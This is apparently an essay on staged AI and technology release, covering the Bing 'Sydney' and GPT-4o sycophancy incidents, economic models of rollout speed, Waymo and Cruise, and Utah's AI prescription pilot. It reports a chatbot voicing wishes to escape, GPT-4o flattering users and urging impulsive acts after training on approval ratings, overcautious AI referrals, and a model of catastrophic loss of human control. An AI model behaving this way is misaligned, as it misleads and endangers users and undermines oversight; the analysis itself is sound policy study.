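On 23 November 2022, before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the following February, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude. The user said that it had answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes the exchange, which *Fortune* magazine could not independently verify. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an earlier chat feature, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and said that what it learned had helped with the new Bing.

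Microsoft first released the new Bing to a limited group. Within days, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot produced declarations of love for him and messages about wanting to escape. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but a complaint had already come from outside the lab, during a test in India. Microsoft did not at first disclose that test, as Semafor pointed out, so outsiders had little reason to look for the complaint.

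The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023) reports that Microsoft had spent months adjusting the models to correct responses of this kind, the earliest from November. The company presumably thought it had done enough. Any chatbot test will produce some strange complaints, and it is hard to know in advance which ones matter.

Microsoft blamed very long conversations for confusing the model. After the launch, it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. Microsoft had staged the number of users but not the length of their conversations, which turned out to matter more. It could have started with this limit and relaxed it as evidence came in.

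### GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually full account of what happened, reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

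OpenAI's automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour had generally given good results. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with others on the old one, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. None of the experts had specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it, although its researchers were studying related problems.

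The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, which it believes helped make the model more flattering. So users' approval both shaped the update and counted as evidence that it was ready. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked being flattered. Li and colleagues' algorithm would also have missed the fault if it had used thumbs-up ratings as its score, and would have widened the release as fast as its rules allowed.

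OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It added tests for flattery to its launch checks. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes along with their known faults.

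These are sensible changes, but volunteers may be a poor guide to how a chatbot affects people who use it for intimate advice, a use OpenAI admitted it had not focused on. The list also doesn't include a promise to release updates more gradually. The update reached everyone in less than two days, but OpenAI took about three to recognise the fault, so most users would have had the flattering version before the company knew about the problem.

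### What a gate needs

A company judges evidence more fairly if it has decided beforehand what would stop a release. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease when the update was ready to launch and most of the figures were favourable. Before vaccinating the first infant in its rotavirus trial, Merck had set the number of cases that would trigger a halt, which left much less room for argument. No list of criteria covers every fault, so a company also needs a rule for unexpected doubts. For instance, an experienced tester's concern could delay the next stage for two days while somebody investigates. A time limit would help, because managers would soon ignore testers who could delay releases indefinitely over a feeling, just as engineers ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms.

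Someone also needs the authority to enforce the criteria. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review their most advanced models before release, and Microsoft says the board reviewed GPT-4. But in April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. This may not have been the model in the November complaint, since Microsoft said Sydney used earlier ones. If the report is right, the board's authority depended on Microsoft choosing to consult it. The clozapine registry was harder to bypass, because pharmacists would not dispense the tablets without a blood count. A developer could similarly set up its systems so that no model reaches users without the board's approval.

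The criteria must measure harm directly, because popularity can be a very poor substitute. A test for flattery might have people describe obviously bad plans to the model and count how often it encourages those plans. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* that many devoted users were upset when OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Their attachment shows that the model was popular, but it may be partly a result of the flattery. The attachment also made the model harder to withdraw, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

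Finally, stopping a rollout is of little use unless the developer can also reverse it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting. Ten days passed before the company could report that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again. OpenAI reduced the flattery on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, but the full rollback took about another day. Engineers can switch users back almost at once if they keep the old version running alongside the new one, though Google notes that this takes twice the computing resources.

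Even an instant rollback does not undo harm the product has already caused. If a man quit his job because a chatbot praised the idea, restoring last week's model does not give him his job back. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release than one that can still withdraw its model.

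## Economic models of how fast to widen a release

Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be good or bad. If everyone uses it, a good one benefits society by 10 points in each period and a bad one harms it by 20. There are two periods, which count equally. A regulator has to decide how much use to allow in the first period, before anyone knows whether the technology is good or bad.

Full release loses 5 points a period on average, so an irreversible release loses an average of 10 over two periods. Never releasing the technology is worth 0. A trial with 10% of users loses half a point on average in the first period. If the trial shows whether the technology is good and the developer can withdraw the product, the regulator will allow full release in the second period only if the technology is good. The second period is then worth 5 points on average, which brings the total value of starting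 with a trial to 4.5.

| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, irreversible | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Full release that reveals the truth, reversible | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| 10% trial that reveals the truth, reversible | −0.5 | +5 | 4.5 |
| 10% trial that reveals the truth, irreversible | −0.5 | +4 | 3.5 |
| Wait, and research reveals the truth | 0 | +5 | 5 |
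| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Economists who have modelled the release of AI disagree about how fast to widen it, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn a technology's risks. Waiting is the best choice if research will reveal the risks anyway, but it achieves nothing if people can discover them only by using the technology.

Learning can justify delay even when immediate release looks worthwhile. Suppose a good technology were worth 24 points a period instead of 10. An immediate, irreversible release would then be worth 4 points over the two periods, but waiting one period to learn whether the technology is good would be worth 12. Releasing in the second period without learning this would be worth only 2, so the information is worth 10.

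Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which is about developing wild land. Developers can wait to build on wild land, but they cannot restore it once they have built. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore demand a larger benefit before allowing development, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. A small trial of a technology preserves most of this value, because most people have not yet adopted the technology.

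### Starting with the least dangerous uses

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that could transform every sector but might prove disastrous. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may have harmful uses. If it does, a disaster occurs at a random time, and some of the sectors that have adopted the technology by then cannot switch back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, even if nobody is using it.

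Suppose the new technology suits every sector equally well. Call its quality *Q*ₙ and the old one's *Q*ₒ, with growth rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. Let *m* be the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, *η* the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and *r* the discount rate. After a disaster, a sector still using the new technology does damage worth *D* times its output. It should adopt the technology when

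*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *mλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*r* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is this year's gain from using the better technology. The right side is the chance of getting stuck with it this year, multiplied by the loss from being stuck forever. That loss includes the output the old technology would have produced and the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

Only *D* differs between sectors, so there is a damage threshold. Sectors below it should adopt now and the others should wait. Writing *h* for *Q*ₒ/*Q*ₙ, the threshold is

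*L* = 1 + (*r* − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − *h*)/(*mλη*) − *h*/(*r* − *g*ₒ)]

It rises as the new technology's advantage grows and the fear of disaster falls. Since *m*, the fear of disaster, is in the denominator, halving it roughly doubles the first term in the brackets. This is why adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, and damage ranges evenly from one to five times output. The two technologies start equally good. With these figures, the formula gives the following path as long as no disaster happens.

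| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors using the new technology if it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, the faster-improving technology leads at first but then falls far behind. The damage it can do grows with its abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the multiple is 500. A sector that delays for a year gives up only one year's gain, so the loss from delay looks small compared with the danger of getting stuck.

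The gradual path is a more dependable result than its timing, which depends heavily on the assumptions. If the discount rate is 5% and nothing else changes, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-improving technology and 36 for the slower one, reversing the order. At the original discount rate, if a disaster would take 2 years on average to appear instead of 20, full adoption takes about 12 or 13 years.

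Faster improvement also stops being a reason for delay in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. In the *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that the same is true if damage stays fixed as the technology improves. They think the assumption that damage grows with ability fits AI better, since a system that writes more convincingly can also spread more convincing falsehoods. That is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks but less so for mistakes, which may become rarer as a system improves.

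The appendix also shows that learning tends to make adoption slow down over time, not accelerate, if sectors differ in how much they would gain from the technology rather than how much damage they might do.

Private companies would adopt too early, because each considers only the damage it would suffer itself. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, and so be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax would delay adoption without changing the order.

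Setting a different tax for each sector would solve both problems, but the regulator would need to know a lot about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation if every company ignores part of the damage, which is the formal case for a restricted domain. The regulator still has to choose the cutoff and the date well, since a long ban on a fairly harmless use could block benefits larger than the damage it prevents.

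### When wider use teaches more

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that if people discover AI's harms by using it, releasing it faster will often be better, especially if they can stop using it later. He disputes the assumption that society learns simply by waiting.

Gans's 2024 manuscript sets out a two-period model. AI brings a benefit *b* at full adoption and, with probability *m*, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so a release to 10% of people has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and only a full release is certain to reveal it.

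If adoption is reversible, the regulator should choose either full release or none. With *w* as the weight on the second period, full release is worthwhile when

*m* < (1 + *w*)*b*/(*d* + *wb*)

(The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff calculation gives a plus.) In the example that opened this section, *b* is 10, *d* is 30 and *w* is 1, so the cutoff is exactly 50%. The example assumed the same chance of harm, which is why full reversible release was worth 0.

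A 10% trial was worth 4.5 points in that example only because it was certain to reveal whether the technology was harmful. Under Gans's assumption, it would miss the harm in nine out of ten harmful technologies. The chance of harm after a clean trial would still be about 47%, too high to justify full release, so the trial would lose half a point without ever leading to one.

If adoption is irreversible, a regulator should often start with a partial release. With the same benefit and damage as before but a 30% chance of harm, full release would be worth 2 points over the two periods if the regulator could not learn from use. If use can reveal the harm, it is better to release to about 58% of people first and widen only if no harm appears, which is worth about 3 points. At a 35% chance of harm, immediate full release would lose 1 point, but a first release to about 46% would gain 1. The prospect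 of learning therefore makes the best first release smaller for an optimistic regulator and larger for a moderately pessimistic one.

Gans accepts that laboratory research can work well for drugs and physical products, but doubts that it can reveal how people will change their behaviour around AI. For example, testing a chatbot in one class might show that it makes essays easier to fake, but not how teaching would change once every student had it. That is a good reason to expect some learning from use, but it doesn't show that learning has to be proportional to the number of users, which the all-or-nothing result depends on.

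Gans's practical advice is more moderate than this result. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Such experiments would be pointless in the reversible version of his model, but they make sense if a small trial reveals much more than its size would suggest.

### How large a trial should be, and who should decide

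Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume exactly that. In their model, a trial with *n* users yields information with probability

(*n*/*K*)^*a*

where *K* is the smallest trial certain to yield it and *a* is less than 1. The first few users therefore teach the most. If *a* is one half and only full release is certain to be informative, a trial on 1% of people has a 10% chance of yielding information, and one on 25% has a 50% chance.

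A larger trial is more informative but exposes more people. For a population of *N*, the best size is

*n* = *K* × (*aGN*/*K*)^(1/(1 − *a*))

up to a maximum of *K*. Here *G* is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss per person in the trial. In the opening example both are 5, so *G* is 1. If *K* is the whole population and *a* is one half, the regulator should test the technology on 25% of people. The trial loses 1.25 points on average and has an even chance of making a 5-point gain possible, for a total of 1.25.

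How common the harm is determines which assumption about learning is more realistic. If a product injures one user in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 people is about nine times as likely to reveal the danger as a trial of 1,000, which is close to Gans's assumption. If it injures one user in 100, a trial of 1,000 is almost certain to reveal the danger, and another 9,000 users would add little.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that setting up a trial has no fixed cost. They acknowledge that if it did, it would sometimes be best neither to test nor to release. This matters for rare harms, because a trial large enough to detect one may be too dangerous, and a smaller trial may be hardly worth organising.

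The paper focuses mainly on disagreement between developers and regulators about the risk. An obvious remedy for harm to others is to tax the developer by the amount of the harm. Suppose the product in the opening example earns its developer 10 points a period and, if it is bad, does 30 points of harm to others. The regulator thinks the product has a 50% chance of being bad, while the developer sincerely believes the chance is only 20%.

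If a tax makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay 6 points a period and earn 10, so it releases the product to everyone. The regulator expects 15 points of harm and would have preferred a trial. The tax would work if both had the same beliefs, but it does not deter a developer that expects so little harm.

The regulator could instead charge the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of 15. This would stop the developer from releasing immediately, but the developer would still choose too large a trial, because it expects good results and a profitable release afterwards. If *a* is one half and *K* is the whole population, the developer would test on 64% of people, while the regulator would choose 25%. The regulator could set a tax that corrects for this if it knew what the developer believed. But that tax is lower for a pessimistic developer,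 so an optimistic one has a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial of a certain size. It then uses the trial results to decide whether the developer may release the product widely or must withdraw it. The rule resembles drug approval, and it works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. However, the regulator must estimate the benefits and dangers, and the proof that the rule is best assumes this estimate is correct. If the regulator overestimates the dangers, the rule will make it too restrictive.

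*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares rules for two competing lines of research and finds that liability, under which developers pay for harm after it occurs, works better than restrictions set in advance in many cases. Liability is more attractive when developers judge the danger accurately and can afford to pay for the harm.

### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The company may discover something because it has reached a larger scale or because time has passed. Some discoveries require both, such as a side effect that appears only when many people have used a product for several years.

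The company may know more than the regulator. It may also be too eager, because it gains more than society if the technology is good or loses less if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know how large either difference is, so it wants the policy whose worst-case result is best.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows so far, and makes that level the company's cap for the current period. As evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates the cap, which can rise quickly after good news or stay where it is after bad news.

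Intuitively, if the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than make the decision itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company knows more, it might stay below the cap. Because the company is keener on the technology than society is, whenever it holds back, society usually has at least as much reason to want that restraint. In those cases, the company's caution can only improve on the result the regulator would have achieved alone.

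Suppose the cap in the opening example allows an irreversible 10% trial, and the company privately discovers beforehand that the technology is bad. If the company cancels the trial, society avoids losing 2 points in each period. The regulator benefits from the discovery without having to ask, and the company has nothing to gain by exaggerating the danger.

The other main theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy, because a regulator can announce a system of taxes and rewards today and regret it next year. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for policies that the regulator would never have a reason to replace, whatever has happened since. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only such policy that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Other policies with the same guarantee would at some point reward the company for scaling up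 further. The regulator would then rather remove the reward, because a company that wants to stop early probably has a good reason.

The model assumes that the company loses something if the technology is bad, since otherwise it would have no reason to hold back. The guarantee may still hold without this assumption. A company that profits from a harmful product will presumably release it as widely as the cap allows, and society will do as well as if the regulator had been in charge. The argument is weaker if a company holds back for reasons unrelated to danger, such as to keep a useful product scarce and expensive.

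A speed limit can also give people time to prepare. In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology may become safe as people develop laws or technical defences, which is harder at a larger scale. An adaptive speed limit remains the best policy, but the regulator has another reason to set it low.

### When safety research is the unknown

A slowdown can make a dangerous technology safer only if someone uses the time productively. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan studies how much a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research will be. His model concerns the development of powerful AI, where the harm is a permanent loss of human control, so nobody can learn about it by letting it happen.

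A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed monthly ceiling. It also wants no stage of development to arrive more than a year late, in case a rival catches up.

Gan takes his figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety and research were as productive as expected. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay, so the two promises are incompatible if safety research is less than 57%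 as productive as expected. Productivity above that level may not be enough either, because the developer also needs some computing power to build the system.

In Gan's solution, the developer begins with safety research alone and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. This is possible because computing power keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late has four times as much. It can then match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety.

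This approach fulfills both promises if safety research is at least about 21% more productive than the minimum any policy would need. At that level of productivity, a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers receive no services for the first two years and, over five years, lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. If safety research is as productive as expected, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and they lose about 4% of the value over five years.

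These figures are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The more useful finding is that a regulator cannot safely promise both a ceiling and a deadline until it has some evidence about the size of that effect.

Gan also distinguishes the risk of creating a stronger system from the risk of continuing to run an existing one. Slowing development delays the creation of stronger systems but does not remove the risk of creating them, and it leaves each existing system running for longer. If the existing system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, running it for an extra year adds about an 11% risk. A slowdown without useful safety research could therefore increase the total risk.

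### Where the models disagree

| Model | How people learn | What they can reverse | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Adoption in some sectors | Begin with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later |
| Gans | By use, in proportion to its scale | All adoption in one version, none in the other | If reversible, release fully or not at all; if not, often release to some people first |
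| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a trial whose first users teach the most | The whole release | Require a trial if the danger is uncertain enough, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By use and by waiting | Nothing | Cap the scale and move the cap as evidence arrives |
| Gan | Through safety research of unknown productivity | Not a catastrophe | Do safety research first, then catch up |

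The disagreement over how people learn is the most important, and for AI it is partly testable. Developers could record when they discovered each serious fault, whether a test or a user revealed it first, and how many people had the model at the time. The records would favour waiting if tests usually found the faults before release, and small trials if a few thousand users usually found them. Gans's case for fast release would be strongest if faults kept appearing only after millions of people had the model. But such records would mostly cover moderate harms, and severe ones may not follow the same pattern.

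Developers can partly test the assumption that a release is reversible by withdrawing a model and measuring how long it takes. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but nobody can recall published weights. It is harder to tell whether users can give a model up. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to abandon chatbots even if the chatbots prove to harm learning. A regulator could ask schools and banks whether they still have the staff and equipment to work without AI, and treat adoption as irreversible in those that don't.

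Whether damage grows with ability probably has no single answer. Tests can show whether newer AI models give more help with cyberattacks, but the damage also depends on defences. The economic models also need the probability of a disaster, which nobody can measure beforehand. Acemoglu and Lensman use 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser disasters. Developers and regulators may reasonably disagree about this probability by a factor of ten.

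The economic models of learning about harm also make a clean record look too reassuring, because they treat AI as one technology that is either dangerous or not. Under that assumption, a year without a disaster makes the next year look safer. But developers keep replacing their AI models, and a new one may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked. The estimated risk should therefore go partway back up with each new AI model, and a regulator using a speed limit should sometimes lower the planned cap for the next one even though nothing has gone wrong with the last.

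## Limiting an AI system to certain places and tasks

Acemoglu and Lensman's rule would bar a risky technology from the sectors where it could do the most damage. Similarly, companies that run driverless cars limit the roads and conditions a car may drive itself in, and don't expand those limits until they think it can handle more.

### The operational design domain

Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the place, time of day, weather, and kinds of road and traffic that the driving system is designed for. For example, a company might let its cars drive day and night on city streets with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, but not on motorways or in snow.

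The limit works only if the car or its operator can detect when the car is about to leave the domain. Location is easy to check, because a driverless taxi carries a detailed map and can plan every route to stay inside the domain. Weather is harder, because a shower can become a flood during a trip and the car's sensors have to detect the change.

When a car reaches the edge of the area or conditions it was designed for, its response depends on how much it can do alone. At level 3 of SAE's scale of automation, the car warns the person in the driver's seat to take over. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car has to respond on its own, normally by pulling over and stopping. The standard calls this reaching a "minimal risk condition". Stopping is usually safer than driving on, but a car that stops in the only open lane can hold up an ambulance.

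Restricting the domain also lets the company roll back quickly. If its cars drive badly in heavy rain, it can take them off wet roads the same day, before anyone has worked out the cause.

### How Waymo widened its domain

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's driverless car project. It expanded mostly by changing one thing at a time: the riders, the city, the type of road, or whether an employee sat at the wheel as a safety driver.

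| Date | Place | Who could ride | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Phoenix suburbs | Volunteers chosen from applicants | Yes |
| October 2020 | Phoenix suburbs | Anyone | No |
| August 2021 | San Francisco | Invited volunteers | Yes |
| March 2022 | San Francisco | Employees | No |
| Late 2022 | San Francisco | Invited volunteers | No |
| January 2024 | Phoenix motorways | Employees | No |
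| June 2024 | San Francisco | Anyone | No |
| November 2025 | Motorways around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles | Some members of the public | No |

Waymo went back to safety drivers in San Francisco, although its cars were already carrying the public without them in Arizona. This was sensible, because wide suburban roads in the desert are a poor test of how a car will handle fog, steep hills and crowds of cyclists. The company opened its service to the public in Los Angeles in November 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

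Self-driving cars came to motorways later than to streets, although motorways have no junctions or pedestrians and are in some ways simpler. A car at 65 miles an hour has less time to correct a mistake, and stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous.

### What the crash figures cover

In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers. By January 2025 the cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The human benchmark was police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for unreported injury crashes.

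Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The largest difference was at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

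The figure for serious injuries is based on only two crashes, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction over 127 million miles, using data up to September 2025. That distance is still less than half the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires.

It seems very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the streets where they operate. Some of the advantage may come from how the comparison is made, since a driverless taxi is often empty and so has fewer people to injure, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The 56.7 million miles were all on surface streets, so the comparison gave no evidence about motorways, where Waymo began carrying the public that November.

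### Recalls

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for a driverless taxi the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026 that show different ways of handling a fault inside the domain.

The first concerned school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past the bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a pupil was crossing, and that schools in Atlanta recorded another six. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo chose to rely on new software. It said every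 affected car had the update by November 2025, and formally recalled more than 3,000 cars in December.

On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, announced an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the independent National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating.

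Crash statistics would have been slow to reveal this fault, because a car can illegally pass many school buses before it hits a child. The schools noticed because they were watching their own buses. Restricting the hours or streets would have cost Waymo some fares but protected the children whether or not the new software worked.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into standing water in San Antonio, on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company restricted its cars' operating domain the same day by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps, and then recalled 3,791 cars. Waymo could act this fast because it owns the whole fleet and did not have to contact thousands of owners.

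The third recall, of 3,871 cars, followed at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed construction zones on motorways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports seven in San Francisco and six in Phoenix. Waymo took all its cars off motorways while it worked on a fix, returning them to the roads where it had the most evidence. That caution looks right, even though passengers had waited years for the motorway service.

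### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to halve its fleet there.

On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour, and she was seriously injured.

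Pulling over is the standard way for a driverless car to make itself safe, and it is the right response to most minor collisions. In the Cruise crash, pulling over caused some of the worst harm because the car's software had misinterpreted the collision. Cruise's limits on where the car could drive did not prevent this, since the crash happened on an ordinary city street of the kind the car was built for.

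Regulators then had to rely on Cruise's account to decide whether the cars could stay on the road. The Department of Motor Vehicles says the video it first saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that employees had tried to play the whole video in several meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging, hoping the video would make it clear without explanation.

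The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the missing information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

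The software fault alone might not have put Cruise out of business, since Waymo has survived several recalls. But a regulator that lets a company expand in steps has to trust what the company reports about each step. Once Cruise had lost that trust, the evidence from its earlier driving was of little use to it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried to limit an AI system by task as well as by place. The system, from the American health company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for people in the state. Neither state nor federal law technically allows this. Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

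The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), limits the system to a list of about 190 drugs. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives, but excludes controlled substances and injections. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

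A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. It passes unclear or complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

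Doctors supervise the system in three phases, each less strict than the last. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check renewals after the system has issued them. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Accounts of these thresholds differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, for instance, gives the first as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test.

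Under the contract's version, 250 patients are spread over 190 drugs, or just over one patient per drug. Even if none of them were harmed, the rate of harm could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. The later spot checks can also easily miss dangerous renewals. If the system issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous, a doctor who checks a random 5% has only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten.

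The contract lists what Doctronic must measure before each gate, including how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no figure that the company has to reach. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) says the first phase must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second can begin. Without a required figure, officials can use their judgement, but they are also open to pressure from a company that wants to start the next phase.

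### Results and criticism

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results from the first five months, which the state released in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

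Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and a doctor would hesitate over about 65 of them. Those 65 patients would not necessarily be in danger. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually sided with the system, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure favors the system because reviewing only disputed cases can only raise the approval rate. Reviewing some undisputed cases as well might have lowered it.

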